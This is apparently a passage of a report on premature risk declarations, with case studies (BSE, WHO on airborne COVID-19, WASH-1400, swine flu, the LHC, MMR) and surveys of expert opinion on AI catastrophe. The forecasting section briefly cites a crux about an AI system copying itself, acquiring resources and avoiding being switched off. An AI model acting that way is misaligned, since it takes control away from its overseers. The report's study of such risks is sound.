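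The analogy with sheep weakened in May 1990, when a pet cat died of a brain disease similar to BSE. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so BSE could apparently infect animals that scrapie did not. That month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the press. Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at Leeds University, wanted the government to destroy infected herds, and a parliamentary committee accused him of drawing sensational conclusions from incomplete evidence. In a debate in the UK Parliament (2001), a speaker drawing on the Phillips report said the official line had not recognised that any other view might be valid.

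On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, announced that ten young people had a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that they had probably caught it through exposure to BSE. The variant has since killed 178 people in Britain. Lacey was right that the risk had been understated, but his warning that the country might lose a generation was far too pessimistic.

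Phillips concluded that ministers had not lied. They believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent an overreaction. But officials who believed the risk was remote also enforced the precautions slackly. The law banned cattle brain and spinal cord from human food from November 1989, yet in 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord on carcasses that abattoirs had passed.

The claim that "beef is safe" was too vague to check, and it rested on a single analogy that one new fact could undermine. Ministers also had not answered their critics. They did better on what would reopen the question, because Southwood's group had recommended watching for unusual cases of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, and the unit that began doing so in 1990 found the ten patients. Ministers could have said that the risk was probably remote but that nobody could rule it out for many years, which was why the rules on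 brain and spinal cord mattered.

### The WHO and airborne COVID-19

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization said on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne, because the droplets that carry the virus are "too heavy to hang in the air" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *FACT CHECK*, 2024). It advised people to stay a metre apart, wash their hands and disinfect surfaces.

The organization's technical advice was more careful. WHO's *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), dated the next day, stated that, on the evidence then available, the virus spread *primarily* through droplets and contact. The WHO also accepted that the virus might float in the air during some hospital procedures, as Michigan Public (2020) reported, and recommended extra protection for staff performing them.

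The brief applied the word "droplet" to particles more than 5 to 10 micrometres across, but many of these particles could drift across a room before landing. In still air, a water droplet 100 micrometres across takes about six seconds to fall 1.5 metres, one of 20 micrometres takes about two minutes, and one of 5 micrometres takes about half an hour. These times ignore evaporation, which shrinks droplets and slows their fall.

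Specialists had warned about airborne transmission before the post appeared. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reports that on 7 February Junji Cao, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the Australian aerosol scientist Lidia Morawska that he feared the authorities would miss this route. In March, according to the Washington Examiner's *World Health Organization insists coronavirus not an airborne disease*, a US government laboratory found that the virus could survive in floating particles, and its researchers called aerosol transmission plausible. Morawska's group emailed the WHO's emergency leaders on 1 April and spoke to them by video two days later, according to Medical Brief. In July she and the American scientist Donald Milton published an open letter supported by 239 scientists.

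The WHO changed its position in stages. In a brief on 9 July, it accepted that people could become infected by inhaling aerosols that carried enough virus, Health Policy Watch reported. The timeline *Changing views of how COVID spreads* treats this as the WHO's first acknowledgement of airborne spread. Advisory Board (2022) dates the acknowledgement to 20 October and says that even then the WHO limited its concern to certain settings, such as crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. In December 2021 the WHO said plainly that aerosols can stay suspended in the air or travel beyond the distance of a conversation.

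Part of the dispute was about the meaning of "airborne". Many hospital infection specialists used the word for diseases like measles, which can infect people up to two hours after the patient has left the room. COVID-19 did not seem to spread that easily. Aerosol scientists called a disease airborne if people caught it by breathing in floating particles at any distance. The WHO's experts could truthfully have said that COVID-19 was not behaving like measles, but few members of the public would have understood its post to mean that.

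Some outside advisers defend the WHO. An article in Medical Brief reports that Dale Fisher, a Singapore physician who chaired the steering committee of a WHO outbreak network, does not think confusion over the word "airborne" had a defining effect on the pandemic. He may be right, since nobody knows how many governments would have improved ventilation earlier if the WHO had used the word sooner. The mask shortage that spring was a reason to reserve the best masks for hospitals, but it was not evidence about how the virus spread.

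The post met none of the five conditions. Its key term was ambiguous, competent experts disagreed with it, and it relied on a cutoff between large and small droplets that physicists could show was set at the wrong size. It also gave no indication of what might change the agency's position. Sandman (2022), a risk communication consultant, argues that the pressure to sound certain is strongest when uncertainty is greatest, and that people who overstate their confidence come to believe it and resist contrary evidence. The three months between the post and the July brief are consistent with that argument, though they could also reflect the slow pace of a large agency.

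### The 1975 reactor safety study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of how likely serious reactor accidents were. It wanted the results partly to advise Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what nuclear companies must pay after an accident. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study, which became known as WASH-1400.

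Rasmussen's team started with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. They estimated each system's chance of failure from the failure rates of its parts. To use invented numbers, suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and the main pump and the backup pump each have one chance in 100 of not starting. If the pumps fail independently, the core loses its cooling once in 10 million years. If there is also one chance in 1,000 that a fire or flood disables both pumps at that moment, the figure becomes about once in 900,000 years. The estimate therefore depends heavily on events that disable several systems at once, for which there were few data.

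The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over as regulator in 1975, published the final study that October. Its press release (quoted in Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1979) said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely than other human activities to cause fatal accidents, and that someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident. The commission's chairman called the study "soundly based and impressive".

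The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) criticized the Rasmussen study. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency worried that people would misuse the results, according to meeting notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has released. The public mostly learned of the study through its executive summary. People widely quoted the summary as showing that reactors were extremely safe, according to *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979).

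After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the summary, the regulator set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In September 1978 the group reported that WASH-1400 was a substantial advance and the best available picture of accident probabilities. It also found that the executive summary described the study poorly, and that the team had ignored or evaded some good criticisms of the draft and had in general greatly understated the margins of error. The reviewers could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low.

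On 18 January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said that it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. It ordered staff to send out the study only with the Lewis review attached, which kept the caveats from getting lost again. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* told television viewers that the government had found some of its own reassurance unfounded. The commission described its position more narrowly in its reply to a letter of 23 January, saying that it had accepted the Lewis report but had not withdrawn support for WASH-1400 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2024).

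Sixty-nine days after the withdrawal, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and shut down the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped, and Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important causes of a meltdown, though people often cite the accident as proof that the study was wrong. One accident could not show whether the chance of dying near a plant was one in five billion or one in five million.

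The 1975 declaration was therefore premature, even though nobody has shown that its main claim was false. It was precise enough to check, but it rested on one team's calculation, came before the team had properly answered its critics, and left out how uncertain the numbers were. The Lewis review would not have overturned a more modest statement that the study had found no sign of a large risk and that its figures might be wrong by a wide margin.

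### The 1976 swine flu programme

In February 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of flu. Tests showed that he and several other recruits had caught a strain related to the 1918 virus, which had killed more than half a million Americans. Within weeks David Sencer, director of the US Centers for Disease Control, proposed vaccinating almost the whole population. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced the programme.

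Joseph Califano, who became health secretary the following year, commissioned a history of these decisions, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), which examines how a possibility turned into a commitment. Its closing chapter, *Reflections*, is especially critical of the memorandum in which Sencer called a pandemic a "strong possibility" and asked for a decision within two weeks. Nearly every expert Sencer consulted thought a pandemic probably would not come. But he and Theodore Cooper, the department's senior doctor, declined to give the president or the health secretary at the time a numerical probability, and were proud of that.

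Several of the scientists estimated the probability and severity of an epidemic, but only as a favour to a colleague who was writing a paper. They disliked doing it because they thought it unprofessional to put numbers on personal judgements. Without numbers, the advisers could agree on vaccination for incompatible reasons. One might expect a mild pandemic, while another might think a pandemic was unlikely but would be severe. *Reflections* points out that both could support the same programme without discussing how they differed.

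One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would lead officials to change course, but nobody answered him. In March, the only doubt Ford had expressed was whether a pandemic would come. There was still no sign of the virus in July, but Cooper was telling him that a pandemic might yet come, so Ford had no basis for reconsidering.

The advisers had also treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision. Manufacturers needed a quick answer because they grow flu vaccine in eggs and had to order them, but the decision to vaccinate could have waited for a second outbreak. State health officials who doubted the programme later said they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months if swine flu had returned. By the summer, Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine and had supported the programme in March, was arguing for stockpiling the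 vaccine.

According to the publisher's summary of Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair*, more than 40 million people were vaccinated against swine flu, but the disease never reappeared. Officials halted the programme in December after linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse and sometimes kills. Later research put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases in all.

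The alarm was defensible, because even a small chance of another pandemic like 1918's could justify making the vaccine. Vaccinating 200 million people would have caused about 2,000 extra cases of the syndrome, and such a pandemic would have killed far more people than that. But one adviser summed up the committee's reasoning as a table with four boxes, in which the only bad outcome was a pandemic without a programme. That table shows no downside to vaccinating everyone against a disease that never arrives, and it leaves out the option of storing the vaccine.

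Ford never said that a pandemic was certain, so this was not the usual kind of declared settlement. Officials treated a vague "strong possibility" as enough to settle a very specific policy, and nobody had set a trigger for reopening the decision. When the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, made a similar criticism, Sencer replied that officials had reviewed the programme three times. *Reflections* answers that such reviews achieve little unless someone has written down the original assumptions in enough detail to compare them with events.

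### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider, at the European laboratory CERN, collides protons at very high energies. Before it started, some people feared that a collision might produce a microscopic black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth. CERN's claim that this would not happen has held, but the argument for it changed twice.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, which is critical of the laboratories, traces how the argument for collider safety changed. In 1999 physicists thought colliders could not make black holes. New theories then suggested that they might, if space has extra dimensions. In 2003 a CERN group replied that any black hole made in a collider would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process that most physicists expect but nobody has observed.

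*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) updated the 2003 study and supported it with evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, strike the earth with energies higher than the collider can reach. A cosmic-ray proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match the collider's planned collisions, and so many of these have struck the earth that their collisions are equivalent to about 100,000 collider programmes.

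The comparison is imperfect because a black hole from a cosmic-ray collision would keep most of the ray's speed and could pass straight through the earth, while the collider's beams meet head-on and might produce one slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. They assumed that Hawking radiation does not exist. If stable black holes could form and grow quickly, cosmic rays would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers can see very old ones.

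This was a real answer to the critics, because it dropped the assumption they doubted and tested the danger against different evidence. CERN deserves more criticism for how it presented the argument. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal history, reports that Giddings and Mangano's case depended on eight white dwarfs, and that the safety group claimed considerably more than they had. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then called the result proof and said it excluded "any possibility" of danger from black holes. Giddings and Mangano also withheld their paper from other scientists until CERN's safety group had used it. When the physicist Rainer Plaga raised new objections shortly before the collider started, they answered only some of his points.

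The 2008 declaration met most of the conditions reasonably well. The claim was specific, and several lines of evidence supported it. But four of the five authors worked for CERN, and nobody announced in advance what would reopen the question, although CERN had revisited it after five years. The words "any possibility" were also too strong, because, as Ord and colleagues have shown, an argument made by fallible people can't rule out every possibility. It would have been enough to write, "We know of no plausible way for the collider to destroy the earth."

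The Large Hadron Collider has run since 2009 without harm, but this adds little to the case that it is safe. We would very probably have seen the same result even if the chance of disaster had been one in a thousand, and if the disaster had happened, nobody would be left to record it. The evidence from white dwarfs is a better reason to believe that the declaration of safety was sound.

### Vaccines and autism

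In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* describing 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders. For eight of the children, parents or doctors linked the start of symptoms to the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). The study had no comparison group, and Wakefield and his colleagues acknowledged that they had not proved a link. But at a press conference Wakefield called for doctors to give the three vaccines separately. Vaccination rates in Britain fell, and measles returned.

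Children usually receive MMR shortly before the age when parents first notice autism, so many cases will follow the vaccine by coincidence. Researchers therefore had to compare vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones. In 2002 Kreesten Madsen and colleagues did so for 537,303 Danish children and found no increase in autism among the vaccinated children. After Japan stopped using MMR in 1993, autism diagnoses in Yokohama continued to rise. Critics also blamed thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury, but diagnoses kept rising after Denmark and then the United States removed it from childhood vaccines.

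The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, strengthened its conclusions as this evidence arrived. In 2001 it found that the evidence went against a link between MMR and autism in the general population, but did not exclude an effect in a small number of children. It judged the evidence on thimerosal insufficient to reach a conclusion. In 2004 it rejected a causal link for both. *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper in 2010, after investigations found that he had misreported how the children were selected and had not disclosed payments from lawyers suing vaccine makers.

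The 2004 declaration met four of the conditions. The claim was specific about the vaccine, the preservative and the disorder. The evidence came from several countries and from studies with different designs, so a single flaw in the data could not explain all of it. Researchers had tested the critics' hypotheses, including new ones as critics raised them. The institute did not set a formal trigger for reopening the question, but scientists kept studying it.

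A later Danish study, published by Anders Hviid and colleagues in 2019, covered 657,461 children, about 1 per cent of whom had been diagnosed with autism. The vaccinated children had a slightly lower rate than the unvaccinated, and the margin of error ruled out an increase of more than about 2 per cent of the usual rate, or 2 extra cases per 10,000 children. The study also found no increase among vaccinated children whose siblings had autism, which bears on the possibility that the institute had left open in 2001.

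In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, under a health secretary who had long promoted a link between vaccines and autism, rewrote its website to say that studies had not ruled out infant vaccines as a cause. A WHO committee on vaccine safety reviewed the research again the following month and found no causal link. Nobody can rule out every possibility, so a standard that required this would leave every safety question open. But the wording of the claim matters, because the evidence is strongest for MMR and thimerosal, and researchers have studied some other vaccines and combinations less directly. The claim that MMR does not measurably raise the risk of autism is as settled as a negative claim in medicine can be. The broader claim that vaccines do not cause autism relies partly on the lack of any plausible mechanism.

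### Counting false alarms

These cases include three failed reassurances and only one failed alarm, which might suggest that officials err mostly by playing risks down. In 2001, the EU's European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies on warnings that governments had ignored. It looked for cases in which precautions had proved unnecessary but found none strong enough to include, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

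A chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) examined 88 cases in which critics had alleged that governments regulated a risk that was not real. Only four counted as clear false alarms, which Irish Environment lists as swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In about 30 of the others, the evidence showed that the risk was real. According to PreventionWeb, the agency concluded that precaution is nearly always beneficial.

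The counting rules explain much of this result. According to a critique published by Cambridge Network, an alarm could count as false only if a government had acted on it and the researchers had high confidence that the risk was low. The researchers rated their own confidence, on a scale where "high" means 67 to 95 per cent. A health scare that campaigners spread for years without persuading any regulator would not count. The critique also questions the agency's ties to environmental groups, which is a reason to check the figures but does not show that they are wrong.

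Counting only well-supported cases is reasonable, but the other 84 were not all justified alarms. About 30 were real risks. The rest, more than half of the 88, include some that are still in dispute and others that did not fit the definition. Among the cases with a clear answer, 4 of about 34 alarms were false, which is about 12 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of all 88. Neither figure is an estimate of how often precautions are mistaken, because critics had picked out the 88 cases and nobody knows how many other precautions there were.

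False alarms are also harder to confirm than false reassurances. If a reassurance is wrong, people eventually fall ill, but when nothing happens after an alarm, its defenders can say that the precaution worked. Before the year 2000, companies spent heavily to fix computers that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or were mostly unnecessary. The agency acknowledges in its introduction to the volume that most of the case studies concern warnings nobody acted on (European Environment Agency), so a reader of both volumes would get a lopsided impression of which mistake is more common.

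### What the cases can support

Here is how the six declarations compare, based on what people could have known at the time:

| Declaration | Precise claim | Independent support | Dissent answered | Argument unlikely to fail | Trigger for reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef is safe (1990) | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| COVID-19 is not airborne (2020) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Reactor risk is very low (1975) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
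| Swine flu is a strong possibility (1976) | No | Partly | No | Cannot tell | No |
| The collider is safe (2008) | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| MMR does not cause autism (2004) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The clearest difference between the declarations that held and those that failed is whether anyone had answered the critics. The two groups do not differ in whether they lacked a trigger. This fits the view that a declaration without a trigger is incomplete rather than premature, although a trigger would have been very useful in the swine flu case.

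The table is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because of hindsight. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how it ended thought that outcome had been more likely all along, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. Similarly, anyone who knows about the deaths from BSE will easily notice how weak the analogy with scrapie was. If BSE had turned out to be harmless to people, the same reader might have praised Southwood for using 200 years of experience with sheep. The European Environment Agency told contributors to its 2001 volume to judge decisions in the spirit of their time, but such instructions only partly work.

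Some of the judgements rest on documents written before the outcome was known. Southwood's warning dates from 1989, Alexander asked his question before the vaccinations began, and Lewis's group reported six months before Three Mile Island. Such documents are better evidence than a later reader's opinion about what officials should have noticed.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Inquiries and historians study famous failures, and almost nobody investigates a minister who correctly said that a food was safe. Suppose that officials make 1,000 declarations about risks, that 100 of them later fail, and that 90 of those 100 had missed at least one condition. How strongly this supports the conditions depends on the other 900, which a study of failures alone leaves out. If 450 of those 900 had also missed a condition, then 540 declarations missed one and 17 per cent of them failed. If only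 90 of the 900 had, then 180 missed one and 50 per cent of them failed.

The conditions are also based partly on cases like these, so the same cases cannot test them independently. The cases do show that each condition describes something that can go wrong in practice, and that people at the time could sometimes see it, but not how much more often a declaration fails when it doesn't meet a condition, or which condition matters most.

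A proper test would start with a random sample of official statements about risk from, say, the 1980s and 1990s, including the forgotten ones. One group of researchers would score each statement using only documents from before its date, with names and places removed where possible. Another group would find out what happened. Even then, many of the alarms would be hard to score, because governments acted on them and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Until someone does such a study, the case for the five conditions depends mainly on the arguments for each.

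## What experts on AI risk agree and disagree about

Whether it was premature to declare a question about AI risk settled depends partly on what experts thought at the time. Most experts who answer surveys think advanced AI could do very serious harm, but they disagree enormously about how likely the worst outcomes are. Some of that disagreement comes from who answers and how the question is worded.

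### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that focuses on threats to humanity's survival, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes its 2023 survey, which was answered by 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 per cent of those contacted. In one question, AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 researchers who answered it, the median was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

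The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very large numbers. Ten invented answers of 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 40 and 84 per cent would give the same median, 5 per cent, and the same mean, about 16 per cent. The two highest answers make up about three quarters of the total, and the other eight have a mean of 4.75 per cent. A newspaper could truthfully report that researchers put the risk at 5 per cent or at 16 per cent, but readers could not learn from either figure how far apart the researchers were.

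AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures. The median answer to the same question had doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave the worst outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent at least a 25 per cent chance.

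The doubling is less dramatic than it sounds, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a few of them change their minds. If the two people in the invented group who said 5 had said 10 instead, the median would also have doubled, but the mean would have risen by only one percentage point.

The response rate is a bigger problem. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or 10 per cent, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. If only a quarter of non-respondents would have put the risk at 10 per cent or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 28 per cent instead of 51. In 2023 AI Impacts compared response rates between groups and found that most were similar. But it could compare only characteristics it knew for everyone on the list, such as where they work, and it does not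 know how worried the non-respondents are. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, as Portfolio.hu notes, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its names from.

### Question wording

Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts framed its questions about extinction. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two questions about such outcomes, drawn from four wordings. The median answer was 5 per cent for three of the wordings and 10 per cent for the other.

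Small changes in phrasing made little difference. This does not fully resolve the critics' objection, because all four wordings mentioned extinction, and reading the word may make people take the possibility more seriously.

Another pair of questions in the same surveys shows how much wording can change the answers. In 2023, researchers on average expected a 50 per cent chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they were 69 years apart. In the next round the gap was still 56 years. Researchers who are this inconsistent about dates may also lack a settled view of the probability of extinction, and may be giving a number because they were asked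 for one.

Estimates from different studies are also hard to compare because the questions define the harm differently:

| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament, 2022 | The same | 3% |
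| 59 people at a meeting of AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| 89 people at a public talk, March 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 50% before the talk, 70% after |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record of predicting political and economic events. They and the AI specialists answered the same questions in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, so the difference between their answers cannot come from how the questions were worded.

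The last row comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk. Soares gave the talk, which was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Half of this self-selected audience already put the risk at 40 per cent or more. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the arguments beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The survey is almost no evidence about expert opinion, but it shows how far the estimates of a self-selected group can be from those of the researchers who answered a similar question.

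According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, while Geoffrey Irving gave about 50 per cent with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because these estimates cover different periods and conditions, they don't show how much the three researchers disagree.

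### The Delphi study of 24 risks

A single estimate of the chance of extinction does little to help an official decide which risks to work on first. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, in three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the following five years.

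The experts did this for two scenarios. In the first, governments and companies carry on as they are. In the second, they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the average chances of catastrophe for some of the highest-rated risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
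| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

In the first scenario, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10 per cent. "Catastrophic" had a much lower threshold here than in the AI Impacts results, beside which these figures look alarming. It meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparably serious damage to something like democracy. A single very destructive hurricane can cost $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasters gave chances of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030 in tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths.

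NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* simplified the results when it reported that more than 270 experts saw a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years. The experts never estimated the overall chance. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. If all 18 could only happen together, it would be 10 per cent. The true figure could be anywhere between the two, and Saeri and colleagues warn against adding the risks up.

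The experts also disagreed about what to worry about most. When each chose three top concerns from the full list, 26.8 per cent picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, followed by power centralization (23.5), disinformation and influence (22.1), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (both 21.6). Even the leading concern was picked only about twice as often as the 12.5 per cent expected if experts had chosen at random. The top concerns did not always match the severity ratings either, as overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity.

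The experts agreed much more on who should act. They mostly thought that general-purpose AI developers and governments were mainly responsible, and that users and the general public were the most exposed. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus only if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60 per cent were exactly on it. Many of the highest ratings for exposure and responsibility met this test, but those in the middle of the scale usually did not. The researchers applied no such test to the severity ratings, where experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was.

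The panel probably leans towards concern. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 of their invitations, which produced 163 of the 272 participants. Others came through routes that included a public self-nomination form. The researchers also acknowledge that specialists may worry most about the risks they study, and each specialist rated only those risks. The study is therefore better evidence of how specialists rank the dangers than of how likely any danger is.

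### Why concerned experts and sceptics stay apart

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagree about AI risk would agree more after examining the question thoroughly. It recruited 11 specialists who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

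A concerned group and a sceptical group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They counted either extinction or a collapse that left humanity with fewer than a million people, or with a tiny fraction of today's economy, for at least a million years. During the project, the concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

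The participants also looked for cruxes, in this case questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. It is harder than it sounds to find one that brings two people closer together. In this invented example, a laboratory will test by 2030 whether an AI system can survive on the internet without human help:

| | Concerned expert | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system passes | 75% | 10% |
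| Estimate of catastrophe today | 20% | 1% |
| Estimate if the system passes | 24% | 5.5% |
| Estimate if it fails | 8% | 0.5% |

Today their estimates are 19 percentage points apart. The gap would shrink to 18.5 points if the system passed and to 7.5 if it failed. The test is a crux because the two people expect different results, so one of them will be surprised. If they had both given the system the same chance of passing, the gap would on average be as wide after the test as before it, assuming the concerned expert remained the more worried of the two, because if one result narrowed the gap, the other would widen it.

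The best crux the participants found was whether the evaluation group now called METR would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair. So most of the disagreement did not depend on anything the participants expected to learn by 2030.

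The participants worked for many hours and could summarize each other's arguments well, so laziness and misunderstanding do not seem to explain their disagreement. Sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. Concerned participants started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. The two groups also disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

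The two groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent and the concerned group 40 per cent. Many sceptics also thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One wrote that a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance.

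Some participants changed their minds, but not necessarily because of the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the growing attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. That is reasonable if the peers have seen new evidence, but it could also start a cascade in which everyone follows everyone else.

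The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, and staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, helped find the concerned group. So the gap between 20 and 0.12 per cent does not measure how divided the whole field is. It is better evidence that people can still disagree after a long, well-informed argument.

### Who counts as an expert

It is unclear who the competent experts on AI catastrophe are, because its probability depends on three conditions. For AI to cause a catastrophe this century, someone must build a sufficiently powerful system, the system must act dangerously or someone must misuse it, and society must fail to stop it. The overall probability is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given both.

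A worried expert might answer the three questions with 80, 50 and 50 per cent, which multiply to 20 per cent overall. A sceptic might answer with 20, 5 and 10 per cent, which multiply to 0.1 per cent. These invented numbers roughly reproduce the gap between the institute's two groups. The two people's answers differ by factors of four, ten and five, which multiply to a 200-fold difference overall.

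Machine learning researchers know most about the first question and a good deal about the second. They have no special knowledge of how governments, armies and companies behave in an emergency, which matters for the third. Political scientists and historians know more about that but may misjudge the technology. Superforecasters are good at turning scattered evidence into probabilities, but they built their record on questions whose answers could be checked within a few years.

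Despite that record, superforecasters have not predicted AI progress well so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with about 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give superforecasters less weight on how quickly AI will improve, but it does not show that the people who predicted progress more accurately are right about extinction, which also depends on the other two questions.

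It is also unclear who counts as an expert within AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 73 per cent of its forecasters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Three quarters of the whole group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from highly advanced AI above 10 per cent. Someone who counts these forecasters as experts will find more alarm in the field than someone who requires a long publication record.

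Published AI researchers also disagree about basic facts. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 of them in October 2026. About 22 per cent said that artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, already existed, while 52 per cent said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so only the broad division means much. Thirty per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major danger to humanity within five years, and 8 per cent found it not at all plausible.

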